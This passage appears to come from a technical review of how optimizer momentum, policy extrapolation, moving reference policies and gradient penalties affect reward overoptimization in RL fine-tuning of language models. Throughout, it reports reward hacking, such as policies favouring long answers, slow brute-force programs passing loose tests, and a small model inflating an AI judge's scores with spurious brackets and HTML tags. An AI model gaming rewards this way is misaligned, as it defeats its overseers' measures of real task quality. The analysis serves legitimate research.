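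SGD reached about the same accuracy as AdamW while changing far fewer weights, but a sparse update can still change behaviour a lot. The number of changed weights doesn't show the KL divergence from the starting model, so these results aren't enough to place the runs on a gold-KL curve.

### Raising the coefficient almost to one

Wang and colleagues followed their bandit analysis with GRPO runs on Qwen3-4B-Base. They held out 1,000 mathematics problems for validation, sampled eight answers to each, and used three random seeds per setting. They compared momentum coefficients (μ) of 0, 0.9 and 0.9992 for SGD with normalized momentum at a learning rate of 0.02, and coefficients of 0, 0.9 and 0.999999 for AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With both optimizers, the highest coefficient gave clearly better validation accuracy than 0.9 or no momentum.

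They then trained Qwen2.5-32B with AdamW at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. After 150 steps, mean accuracy over three seeds was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% at μ = 0.9 and 46.1% at μ = 1 − 10⁻⁹. They tried only one learning rate on this larger model, so it's unclear whether a better-tuned run with ordinary momentum would have caught up.

Adam can train with a momentum coefficient this close to 1 only because of its bias correction, which keeps the updates from becoming so small that the model barely moves. Each corrected update uses almost exactly the plain mean of all gradients since the start of training, so over 150 steps, coefficients of 1 − 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻⁹ behave almost identically.

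The plain mean gives early gradients more influence. Leaving aside Adam's rescaling, the first gradient enters all 150 updates, with coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so it contributes 5.6 times as much to the final weights as it would without momentum. The 75th gradient contributes 0.7 times as much, and the last 1/150 as much. The coefficients still add up to 150 across all gradients, so a constant gradient would move the weights as far as it would without momentum.

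The higher accuracy probably doesn't come from less noise. If each gradient carries independent noise of the same size, momentum nearly doubles the variance of the noise in the final weights. Halving the learning rate divides this variance by four, to about half of what it would be without momentum at the full learning rate. Wang and colleagues also combined a very high μ with half the learning rate. Final accuracy varied little between seeds and was slightly better than with μ = 0.9 at the full learning rate.

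They didn't study flawed rewards, but the shift towards early gradients could matter for overoptimization. Suppose an exploitable flaw first affects the gradient at step 100 of 150. Without momentum, the remaining 51 gradients all count in full. With the plain mean, their combined weight is only about 10, so the policy would learn the exploit much more slowly. The plain mean wouldn't cause this delay for a flaw that affects the gradient from the start, such as a preference for long answers. If that flaw's effect was strongest early on, the policy would learn to exploit it more than it would without momentum.

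### Stale gradients or noisy ones

Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues found a consistent benefit from the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9 over no momentum, but they disagree about why. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test higher values.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that old gradients are misleading in reinforcement learning because the policy produces its own training data, so the data and the best update direction change as it learns. As evidence, they compared the current gradient with the stored average of past gradients at step 50 of training Qwen3-1.7B to write code. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.997 in supervised training but −0.007 in reinforcement learning, so in reinforcement learning the two directions were almost unrelated.

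Noise could produce the same result even if the best direction never changed. If the noise in each gradient is 20 times as large as the gradient's mean, the expected cosine at μ = 0.9 is about 0.01. Wang and colleagues favor this explanation, which is consistent with their bandit analysis.

Their runs with very high μ help decide between the two. If old gradients were mostly misleading, averaging all of them should have reduced accuracy, but it increased accuracy at both model sizes. Old gradients were evidently useful in this setup, at least over 150 steps. The result could differ in a longer run, or in one where the policy changes more.

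The success of the high coefficients is weaker evidence for the formula used to choose them. In the bandit, the upper limit on η/(1 − μ) is 1/(4λ), or 25 at the KL weight of 0.01 used in these runs. Wang and colleagues used this limit to choose 0.9992 for SGD. The AdamW setting for the 32-billion-parameter model gives a ratio of 2,000, far above the limit, and still worked. The successful settings all have a memory about as long as the whole run, or longer.

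### Momentum past the clipping limit

Momentum can also weaken clipping, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO. Both methods often make several updates on one batch of responses. For each token, they compute the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio rises above a limit, commonly 1.2, clipping sets that token's gradient to zero. It does the same for a token with a negative advantage if the ratio falls below a lower limit.

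Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that clipping removes only the current gradient. Momentum's stored average still contains gradients from before the token's ratio reached the clipping limit, so it keeps moving the weights in the same direction. The clipped term doesn't pull the ratio back. A KL penalty may do so, but it's often weak.

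Suppose each update initially raises the logarithm of the ratio for one token with a positive advantage by 0.05, both in a run without momentum and in one with μ = 0.9 and a velocity that has already settled. After four updates, the ratio in both runs is e^0.2, or 1.22, and clipping removes the gradient. The ratio then stays there without momentum, but with momentum its logarithm rises by a further 0.045, 0.0405, 0.0365 and so on.

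| Update | Ratio without momentum | Ratio with μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| Many | 1.22 | 1.92 |

Adam keeps the parameters moving for longer than momentum alone does, because its average of squared gradients also decays, which shrinks the denominator of the step. If ρ is the decay rate of that average, the step after k updates with zero gradient is (μ/√ρ)^k times its earlier size. At μ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, the step is still 92% of its earlier size after one such update and 67% after five, compared with 90% and 59% for momentum alone.

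Fontana and colleagues derive this effect mathematically and report no training runs that measure it. In a real batch, other tokens still have gradients on the same weights, and these may reduce or increase the overshoot. The overshoot lasts only until the next batch, when the policy produces new responses and the ratios start again from 1.

Clipping limits movement within one batch but not over a whole run, so it can't prevent overoptimization by itself. Overshoot probably makes each batch move the policy further, so the gold peak comes earlier. It could also change the gold-KL curve, since the extra movement follows old gradients and clipping limits only the current ones. Overshoot can't explain the gains that Wang and colleagues found, because they made only one update per batch, when every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

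### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Wang and colleagues gave a response a reward of 1 if the answer in its last 300 characters matched the known answer, and 0 otherwise. They used the same rule for validation on held-out problems, which tests whether learning carries over to new questions but can't reveal flaws in the rule. For example, a response that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning would score 1 in both training and validation, so validation accuracy could rise even if the reasoning got worse.

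The code experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues come slightly closer to a test with a gold reward. They evaluated Qwen3-1.7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on HumanEval+, which adds more thorough tests to the same problems. At the shorter response limit, the AdamW model's success rate fell from 44.0% to 37.0% under the stricter tests, and the SGD model's fell from 49.3% to 44.1%. The AdamW model's drop was 1.8 points larger, or about three problems. Even a larger difference couldn't isolate the effect of momentum, because AdamW and SGD also differ in their step sizes. Neither model trained on the HumanEval tests, so the drops show that some solutions were incomplete, but not necessarily that the models learned to exploit the tests.

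### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary momentum alone under a flawed reward and then score the resulting policies with a gold reward. Such an experiment could be fairly small. It could start from the setup in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the reference policy and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold reward. AlpacaRM labels pairs of responses, and proxy reward models are trained on those labels. Instead of selecting among sampled responses, as that paper does, the new experiment would train the policy with GRPO.

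Best-of-n sampling could first show whether the proxy has exploitable flaws. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that merely keeping high-scoring outputs can concentrate probability on a proxy's mistakes, so exploitation needs neither momentum nor gradients. If gold reward falls as n grows, the proxy is flawed enough to use in the momentum experiments. If it doesn't fall, the proxy may still fail in training, because reinforcement learning can reach a much higher KL. Choosing the best of 12,600 responses, the number per prompt in the Pythia experiments, gives a KL of at most about 8.4.

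The main runs would compare μ = 0, 0.9 and a value near 1, using normalized momentum with bias correction. Three learning rates for each coefficient and three seeds for each combination make 27 runs, or 54 with both SGD and AdamW. Each run should continue well past its gold peak, recording proxy reward, gold reward, KL and response length at regular intervals. With AdamW and no KL penalty, matching the runs' speeds requires adjusting the learning rate, since Fontana and colleagues prove that changing the scale of the reward leaves the updates practically unchanged.

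Using one update per batch in the main comparison would prevent clipping from affecting the results. A second group of runs, with eight updates per batch, could measure how far momentum moves probability ratios past the clipping limit and whether that extra movement changes gold reward at equal KL.

Two deliberately flawed proxies would test the prediction about early gradients. One could overrate long answers from the first step. The other could give a very high score to a phrase that the starting policy almost never uses, so that the exploit appears only later. A momentum coefficient near 1 should delay the second exploit but not the first. If it only slows training, gold reward at equal KL will be the same as with ordinary momentum.

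A version of this experiment could use programming tasks, which need no reward model. The training reward would come from a few of each problem's tests, and the gold reward from the full set, which the policy never trains on. A program that passes the few tests but fails the rest gets proxy reward without solving the problem, and the experimenters could count such programs at every checkpoint.

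## Experiments that extrapolate policies

Whereas momentum lengthens single optimizer steps, some methods extrapolate whole policies by moving the weights further in the direction they changed during a round of training or an entire run. With language models, moderate extrapolation has usually raised scores and strong extrapolation has lowered them. The decline may reflect overoptimization, or extrapolating too far may simply damage the model. The judges that award the scores also often share the biases of the reward used in training. Experiments with correct rewards help to separate these effects.

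### Whole PPO rounds under the true reward

Outer-PPO, the method that treats a whole PPO round as one step, allows a direct comparison of damped and extrapolated steps. If a round starts at θₖ and ends at θₖ*, the next round starts from

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α(θₖ* − θₖ)

With α = 1 this is ordinary PPO. A second version applies Nesterov momentum to the displacements θₖ* − θₖ. Tan and colleagues tested both versions on 14 tasks from three suites: Brax (robot simulations), Jumanji (decision problems such as puzzles) and MinAtar (simplified Atari games). The agents trained on the tasks' true rewards, so they had no proxy to exploit.

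Ordinary PPO, tuned with 600 trials per task, served as a strong baseline. For outer-PPO, Tan and colleagues froze the best settings from the first 500 trials and searched only over α and μ, so its tuning budget was no larger. With 64 seeds per task, choosing α separately for each task improved performance by 5–10% on Brax and Jumanji but not on MinAtar. The best values ranged from 0.5 to 2.3, so some tasks did better with damping and others with extrapolation. Using one α for a whole suite gave no significant gain.

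Nesterov momentum also helped on Brax and Jumanji, though less. The settings that did best on average on both suites were α = 0.7 and μ = 0.5. These give an effective factor α/(1 − μ) of 1.4, close to the best α without momentum, which was 1.6. Momentum may therefore have helped mainly by lengthening the steps.

Even though the reward was correct, average returns fell steeply when the factor α exceeded 2.5 on Jumanji and 1 on MinAtar. Tan and colleagues point out that a step with α above 1 can leave the region where the round's data are reliable and so produce a worse policy than the previous one. A peak in gold reward at an intermediate α therefore shows overoptimization in a language model only if the proxy reward keeps rising after gold reward starts to fall.

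### Predicting where a batch leads

*Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates over a much shorter distance, within a single batch of responses. Each update on a batch needs its own backward pass to compute a gradient. The paper's method, predictive repositioning (PrePO), makes two trial updates and predicts where K updates would end.

With AdamW, the prediction treats each weight separately. Let z₀ and z₁ be the weight's first two update directions and r their ratio z₁/z₀, which the method keeps within fixed limits. PrePO assumes that every later movement is r times the one before. Leaving aside weight decay, the predicted endpoint is

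θ̂ = θ₀ − η [ z₀ + z₁(1 + r + … + r^(K−2)) ]

PrePO then discards the trial updates and returns to θ₀. It moves a fraction c of the way to θ̂, computes a fresh gradient there and takes one real step. Using this fresh gradient limits the damage from a bad prediction. The procedure takes three backward passes whatever the value of K.

The main experiments used K = 5 and c = 0.5. With these settings, a weight that keeps a steady pace moves about 3.5 ordinary steps (2.5 from the prediction and one from the correction), while a weight that reverses direction moves at most two. A higher learning rate would lengthen both movements by the same factor.

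Swapnil and colleagues trained three models on math problems for 400 steps each. They compared PrePO with GRPO and with SFPO, an earlier method that performs all K updates before repositioning. The table shows how many steps each method needed to reach GRPO's best accuracy, and its final mean accuracy on six tests.

| Model | GRPO steps | SFPO steps | PrePO steps | GRPO final | PrePO final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
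| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 392 | 204 | 113 | 36.3% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 285 | 135 | 90 | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 387 | 107 | 79 | 45.8% | 49.2% |

Including the time to generate responses, PrePO reached the target 2.1 to 3.4 times faster than GRPO, but all methods used the same learning rate. In runs with Muon, an optimizer that updates whole weight matrices at once, the fitted ratio stayed near 0.96. Most movement therefore hardly slowed, and PrePO acted much like a step 3.5 times as long. Swapnil and colleagues prove that a uniformly longer step becomes unstable in sharply curved directions where PrePO stays stable. Running GRPO at about three times the learning rate would show how much this difference matters in practice.

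In a smaller experiment on programming, PrePO and GRPO seem to differ only in how quickly they improve. After 20 steps, PrePO's success rate on HumanEval+ was 66.8%, compared with 55.4% for GRPO. After 190 steps, the rates were 71.1% and 70.2%.

PrePO stops extrapolating when the entropy of the policy's token choices, a measure of their variety, changes sharply. It then sets c to zero for the rest of training. In 300-step runs, this happened after roughly 85 steps. Without this safeguard, mean accuracy on one model was 31.1% instead of 38.9%. Training rewarded correct answers, so the drop in accuracy probably came from overshooting rather than from a flawed reward.

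Response length, a common target of reward hacking, increased with c in the Muon runs. Responses started at about 740 tokens and ended at 745, 746, 761 and 779 tokens for c = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The differences persisted long after extrapolation had stopped. With AdamW and K = 10, however, length did not increase consistently with c.

### A Nesterov step between rounds of DPO

Training on preferences relies on a less trustworthy reward. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, added extrapolation to iterative DPO. In each round the current policy πₜ writes responses, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains a new policy π̂ₜ₊₁ with πₜ as its reference. This resembles a proximal-point method, which repeatedly optimizes an objective plus a penalty for moving away from the previous solution. Nesterov momentum is known to accelerate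 such methods, so He and colleagues inserted an extrapolation step between rounds:

log πₜ₊₁ = log π̂ₜ₊₁ + μ( log π̂ₜ₊₁ − log π̂ₜ ) + constant

The next round starts from πₜ₊₁, but the final output is the trained policy before extrapolation. The experiments extrapolated the weights, which only approximates extrapolating the policy itself.

Their theorem bounds the difference in reward between the best possible responses and the policy's responses after T rounds. One term in the bound comes from incomplete optimization and is proportional to (1 − μ)λ/T. The other comes from limited data and is proportional to 1/(1 − μ). At μ = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, the first term is 30% smaller and the second 43% larger than at μ = 0.

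The reward in this theorem is the one that generates the preference labels. In the experiments, the labels came from PairRM, a separate reward model, so faster convergence means reaching the responses PairRM ranks highest sooner. The three-response bandit shows how this can lower gold reward. If λ = 1 and each round reaches its optimum, accelerated preference optimization (APO) takes the strength s to 1, 2.3 and 3.69 in three rounds, compared with 1, 2 and 3 without extrapolation. Both methods move along the same line, but gold reward ends at −0.01 with APO and 0.30 without extrapolation.

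He et al. trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
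| Starting model | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| Round 1, both methods | 25.4% | 30.7% | 2,369 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 26.9% | 32.5% | 2,529 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 30.0% | 37.6% | 2,736 |
| APO, extrapolated after round 1 | 28.2% | 35.8% | 2,640 |
| APO, round 2 | 29.6% | 37.5% | 2,636 |
| APO, round 3 | 31.7% | 39.4% | 2,950 |

Two rounds of APO nearly matched three rounds of DPO, and APO finished 1.8 points ahead with answers 8% longer. Answer length is the only indication in these results of how much each policy had changed. Interpolating between DPO's second and third rounds suggests a length-controlled win rate of about 28.5% at 2,640 characters. The two APO policies with answers of about that length scored 28.2% and 29.6%, so APO seems to have changed the policy in much the same way as DPO, but faster.

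The advantage is also small compared with the noise. After the first round, extrapolating with μ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gave length-controlled win rates of 25.3%, 28.2% and 24.4%. Such small changes to the weights are unlikely to affect quality so much and so irregularly. He and colleagues tried six values after that round and chose 0.3 because it scored best on the same benchmark they use to report the final result.

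The results are less favorable on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. The starting model averaged 7.64, while iterative DPO ended at 7.43 and APO at 7.53. APO's score on writing, role-play, extraction, science and humanities rose from 9.31 to 9.57 over the three rounds. But the published averages imply that the mean score on mathematics, coding and reasoning fell from 5.1 for the starting model to 4.6 for iterative DPO and 4.1 for APO. He and colleagues respond that the training data were not designed for mathematics or code. That explains why these scores didn't rise, but not why they fell, or fell further with extrapolation. Chance may account for some of the difference, though, because the three areas have only 30 questions in total.

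### Extending the line from the initial to the aligned model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, extrapolated finished models without further training. Their method, ExPO, takes the weights θ₀ of a model fine-tuned on example answers and the weights θ₁ of the same model after DPO or RLHF, and forms

θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), with α above 1

The paper's own coefficient is α − 1. If Ω(θ) measures how well a model matches human preferences, a first-order approximation gives

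Ω(θ(α)) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + (α − 1) ∇Ω(θ₁) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

Extrapolation therefore helps if Ω is still rising at θ₁ in the direction of training. Zheng and colleagues consider this likely because KL penalties and noisy reward signals leave most models undertrained. Extrapolation past the gold peak reduces quality, as in the bandit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ExPO can also amplify spurious features learned in training, such as a preference for longer responses.

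They applied extrapolation to twelve public models with between 1.8 and 70 billion parameters. For each model, they tried values of α from 1.1 to 1.5 and kept the one that scored highest on an open reward model not used to train any of the twelve. This amounts to early stopping along a straight line, using a second reward model's scores to choose the stopping point. Seven models received α = 1.5, the largest value tried, so the search didn't find where their scores stop rising.

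All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the raw win rate rose by 4.4 points on average, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.1. One 20-billion-parameter model gained 10.1 points in raw win rate and 2.4 in length-controlled win rate.

Zheng and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that the benefit of extrapolation depends on earlier training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on different shares of a set of 61,000 preference pairs, then extrapolated each resulting model.

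| Share of data | Best α | Held-out reward, before → after | Length-controlled win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 3.13 → 4.79 | 9.1% → 14.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.59 → 5.82 | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 4.37 → 6.08 | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 5.30 → 5.80 | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 5.66 → 5.81 | 17.3% → 20.2% |

In each of these searches, the best α was below the largest value tried. Models trained on more data reached their turning point at a smaller α. Held-out reward rose most, by 2.23, for the model trained on 10% of the data, and rose by 0.15 for the model trained on all of it. For the model trained on 40% of the data, even slight extrapolation made responses much longer. Rewards were generally highest when responses were 500 to 600 tokens long, although responses could keep growing beyond that. With 20% of the data, raising the learning rate or training for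 more epochs improved the model before extrapolation but lowered the highest reward it could reach with extrapolation.

After extrapolation, the five models' peak scores ranged from 14.7% to 21.3%. The peaks should have been about equal if the models lay on one path, so the range suggests that the direction of extrapolation affects the best attainable score. But the peaks don't vary smoothly with the amount of data, so differences between training runs may explain part of the range. The decline at large α resembles overoptimization, but it could also be the kind of damage seen in outer-PPO under a correct reward. Zheng and colleagues did not report KL or track how the reward that DPO maximizes changed as α increased.

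### What a judge's score measures

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores are proxy rewards, and their errors can overlap with those of the reward used in training. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) explains that human raters disproportionately favor longer outputs and that reward models learn this preference. In ExPO's controlled experiment, GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and a later version of GPT-4 judged the results. Extrapolating towards what GPT-4 prefers should raise the judge's scores even where GPT-4 is wrong.

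He and colleagues answer the objection about length by arguing that both people and GPT-4 favor longer answers, so the fair measure is the length-controlled win rate, on which APO still wins. They also note that APO's second round matched DPO's third with shorter answers, and they attribute the growth in length to PairRM's rankings, not to extrapolation. They are probably right about where the bias comes from, but a method that moves faster towards PairRM's preferences will also acquire that bias faster.

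Length control is only a partial remedy because it doesn't adjust for a confident tone or elaborate formatting. Zheng and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled win rates and human rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But that correlation is for models in general, and it may be weaker among models pushed specifically towards the preferences of a similar judge.

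ExPO had mixed results on tests with known answers, which don't need a judge. All twelve public models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, so the gains weren't merely stylistic. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, six improved and six got worse. One Llama-3 model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 67.3% to 59.6%, even though its judge scores rose by 1.8 points in length-controlled win rate and 0.37 on MT-Bench.

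### Follow-ups to ExPO

The published version of ExPO, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), again found that extrapolation lets a model trained for 20% of the steps outperform a fully trained one. The first ExPO paper had found that extrapolating from a pretrained model through its fine-tuned version produced a worse model, but *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) later obtained better models by extrapolating at this stage and then merging the results. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), extending the line between a realistic and an adversarial scenario generator quickly made the models unstable and sharply lowered their preference rewards. Adding multiples of separately learned preference vectors worked much better.

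In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) extrapolated logits instead of weights. At each token, they added 1 − α times the reference model's logits to α times the aligned model's. If the aligned model was trained with KL weight λ, this approximates the optimum for a weight of λ/α, so α = 2 acts like halving the KL penalty.

The first experiment used the combined logits as a teacher for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, accuracy was 41.3% at α = 1.5, 37.5% at α = 2 and 29.6% at α = 10. Responses got shorter as α increased, from about 8,100 tokens to 6,000. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact peak is uncertain, but accuracy also fell on the 500-problem MATH-500 test, from 85.2% to 81.6%.

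Zhu and colleagues applied the extrapolation to chat models during generation, and whether it seemed to help depended on which judge score they used. As α rose from 1 to 2, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate rose from 11.0% to 21.8% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its raw win rate rose from 11.9% to 14.9%, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 11.5% to 12.7% at α = 1.5, then fell to 12.0% at α = 2. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's length-controlled win rate fell from 9.1% to 7.2% over the same range of α, while its raw win rate barely changed.

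### Amplifying and suppressing an exploit

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about extrapolation with a flawed reward. Starting from the same model, they trained separate policies on competitive programming problems, where a correct program must also run fast enough on large inputs. The rewards differed in strictness. A loose reward used only tests with small inputs, so a slow, brute-force program could pass, while the strictest reward used every test. They then extended the line between a loosely trained policy (α = 0) and a strictly trained one (α = 1).

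The evaluation used new problems with the full set of tests, so the solve rate is a gold reward. It also recorded why programs failed. Exceeding the time or memory limit was the sign of exploitation, though some programs that did so also contained hidden bugs. When Zheng, Chambon and colleagues allowed 100 times as much running time, between 16% and 40% of those programs passed every test.

Extrapolating below α = 0, past the loosely trained policy, produced more of these failures than any trained policy had, while extrapolating above α = 1 produced fewer. On 141 problems that both policies solved, correct programs from the policy at α = 2 ran 1.14 times as fast on average as those from the strictly trained policy. The pattern appeared in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in tasks with and without tools.

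On hard problems, however, the solve rate hardly changed between α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. Wrong programs became more common as slow ones became rarer. Within that range, neither removing the exploit nor amplifying it had much effect on gold reward. At more extreme values the solve rate fell, mainly because models ran out of tokens before producing a usable program. Without the record of why programs failed, an experimenter could easily have mistaken this drop for overoptimization.

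## Experiments that move the reference policy

The KL penalty holds a policy near its anchor, so moving the anchor changes where training can go even if the optimizer stays the same. Experimenters have moved the anchor in two ways. A hard reset copies the current model into the anchor at fixed intervals, which returns the penalty to zero. A soft update makes the anchor an EMA of the policy's weights, with update rate τ. The two can be nearly equivalent. An anchor that resets every 200 steps is about 100 steps old on average, and an EMA with τ = 0.01 lags the policy by 99 steps. But with τ = 0.6, the lag is less than one step.

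In some language model experiments, gold reward with a moving anchor has risen well above anything a fixed anchor achieved. This differs from the bandit, where k converged rounds at KL weight λ ended where a single run at λ/k would, so moving the anchor only weakened the penalty. If language models behaved the same way, moving the anchor would make overoptimization worse at a given λ and leave the best attainable gold reward unchanged.

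### Resets in a summarization task

Ackermann and colleagues tested hard resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with a design much like that of Gao and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries from the starting policies, and each proxy reward model was trained on such labels. Ackermann and colleagues then trained the policies with a variant of GRPO that makes one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Resets normally came every 200 steps. For the Pythia models, they tuned the KL weight separately for runs with and without resets.

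The table shows how often, in percent, the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Model | Starting policy | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed anchor | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

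With GRPO, resets added about 16 points for the smaller model of each family and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B. That model already scored 82.5% with a fixed anchor, so it may have had little overoptimization left to remove. The results have no error ranges, and Pythia 1B outscored Pythia 2.8B when both used resets, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, though the 16-point gains are less likely to be.

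On a plot of gold reward against KL from the starting model, no fixed penalty weight matched the run with resets, which suggests that the pattern wasn't just the result of too strong a fixed penalty. For Pythia 1B, the search covered fixed weights from 0.03 to 0.08, and weights from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The fixed range includes 0.043, roughly the fixed weight that corresponds to seven full intervals at λ = 0.3.

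Ackermann and colleagues also kept the anchor fixed and weakened the penalty on a schedule, using λ/i in the i-th interval. If every interval converges, this has the same optimum as resets at each stage. The schedule did noticeably better than a constant weight but worse than resets. Together with the higher gold reward from resets at similar proxy reward, this result is good evidence that resets changed the gold-KL curve for Pythia 1B and didn't just move the stopping point.

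In runs of 1,500 steps, longer intervals between resets generally gave more gold reward for the same KL. Ackermann and colleagues settled on 200 steps only because 400 took too much computation. The benefit seems to depend on how long the policy spends under a strong penalty after each reset. If it came from loosening the penalty, frequent resets should have helped most.

### What happens between resets

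Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatness. To test this, they tracked the gradient norm, sharpness and proxy error while training Pythia 1B with resets. They estimated sharpness by perturbing the weights in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in average proxy reward. To measure proxy error, they sampled pairs of summaries from the current policy, labeled them with the gold model, and computed the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on those labels.

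After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and proxy reward climbed quickly. Once proxy reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and proxy error all fell, so the next interval began with a proxy that was more accurate on the policy's own responses. Training past the point where reward stalls might therefore be useful. Ackermann and colleagues took the idea of resets from ProRL, a 2025 method for reasoning models, but ProRL reset the anchor as soon as reward stalled.

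The falling gradient norm is weak evidence by itself, because the gradient shrinks as training approaches any optimum, whether sharp or flat. The falls in sharpness and proxy error are more informative, but all three follow the same cycle, so anything else that changes with time since the last reset could have caused them. Proxy error also depends on which pairs the policy produces, because the loss is lower when two summaries clearly differ in quality, even if the proxy is no better.

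The theory gives little reason to expect flattening in these runs. Ackermann and colleagues rely on the implicit gradient penalty that Barrett and Dherin derived for gradient descent, but they trained with Adam at its default settings. For those settings, Cattaneo and colleagues' formula predicts the opposite effect, and it applies only after about 1,000 steps, five times the length of an interval.

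### Penalizing the gradient directly

A more direct test of the flatness explanation is to add the gradient penalty to the objective. Ackermann and colleagues did this without computing second derivatives. Each update takes the gradient of the loss twice, once at the current weights and once after a tiny step uphill:

g = ∇L(θ)
g′ = ∇L(θ + εg)
update direction = g + γ(g′ − g)/ε

For small ε, (g′ − g)/ε is approximately the Hessian times the gradient, which is the gradient of ½‖∇L‖². The update therefore approximately minimizes L + (γ/2)‖∇L‖², where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so the method needs no extra generation.

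In the mathematics runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the two g terms cancel and the update uses only g′, the gradient at a point slightly behind the current weights. This resembles ordinary momentum's use of old gradients and is nearly the reverse of a Nesterov step.

The clearest results come from grade-school math problems (GSM8K), with accuracy on the known answers as the gold reward. In one set of runs, the training reward came from a rule-based check of the answer. In the other, it came from a small AI judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Both rewards also included points for formatting. The table shows test accuracy in percent after training, averaged over three seeds for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

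| Reward | Model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer check | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| AI judge | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy soon learned to exploit the judge, partly by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early and then declined. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The gradient penalty prevented most of this. It added only 3 to 4 points over no penalty when the reward checked the answer, but 20 points or more with the judge. Most of the benefit therefore came from limiting exploitation of the judge rather than from better training in general.

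The table probably overstates how much the gradient penalty raises the best attainable accuracy. Without a penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% at the end, so an early checkpoint would have done much better. With the judge, the gradient penalty still beat the KL penalty by 12 to 17 points. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these tasks.

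They also compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano both to supply the training preferences and to judge the results. They stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, so this is closer to a comparison of peak win rates. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they repeated the whole pipeline three times, including the starting policy and the reward model. The table gives win rates in percent.

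| Pipeline | KL penalty, fixed anchor | KL penalty, resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 42.4 | 40.2 |

The gradient penalty beat the fixed anchor in all three pipelines, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets beat it only in the third, which had the most accurate reward model. If resets helped by keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, they should have helped most when the reward model was weak. Resets also did slightly better than a fixed anchor on the 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% against 16.9%) but worse on the 3-billion-parameter one (49.2% against 52.8%), so the large gains from summarization didn't carry over.

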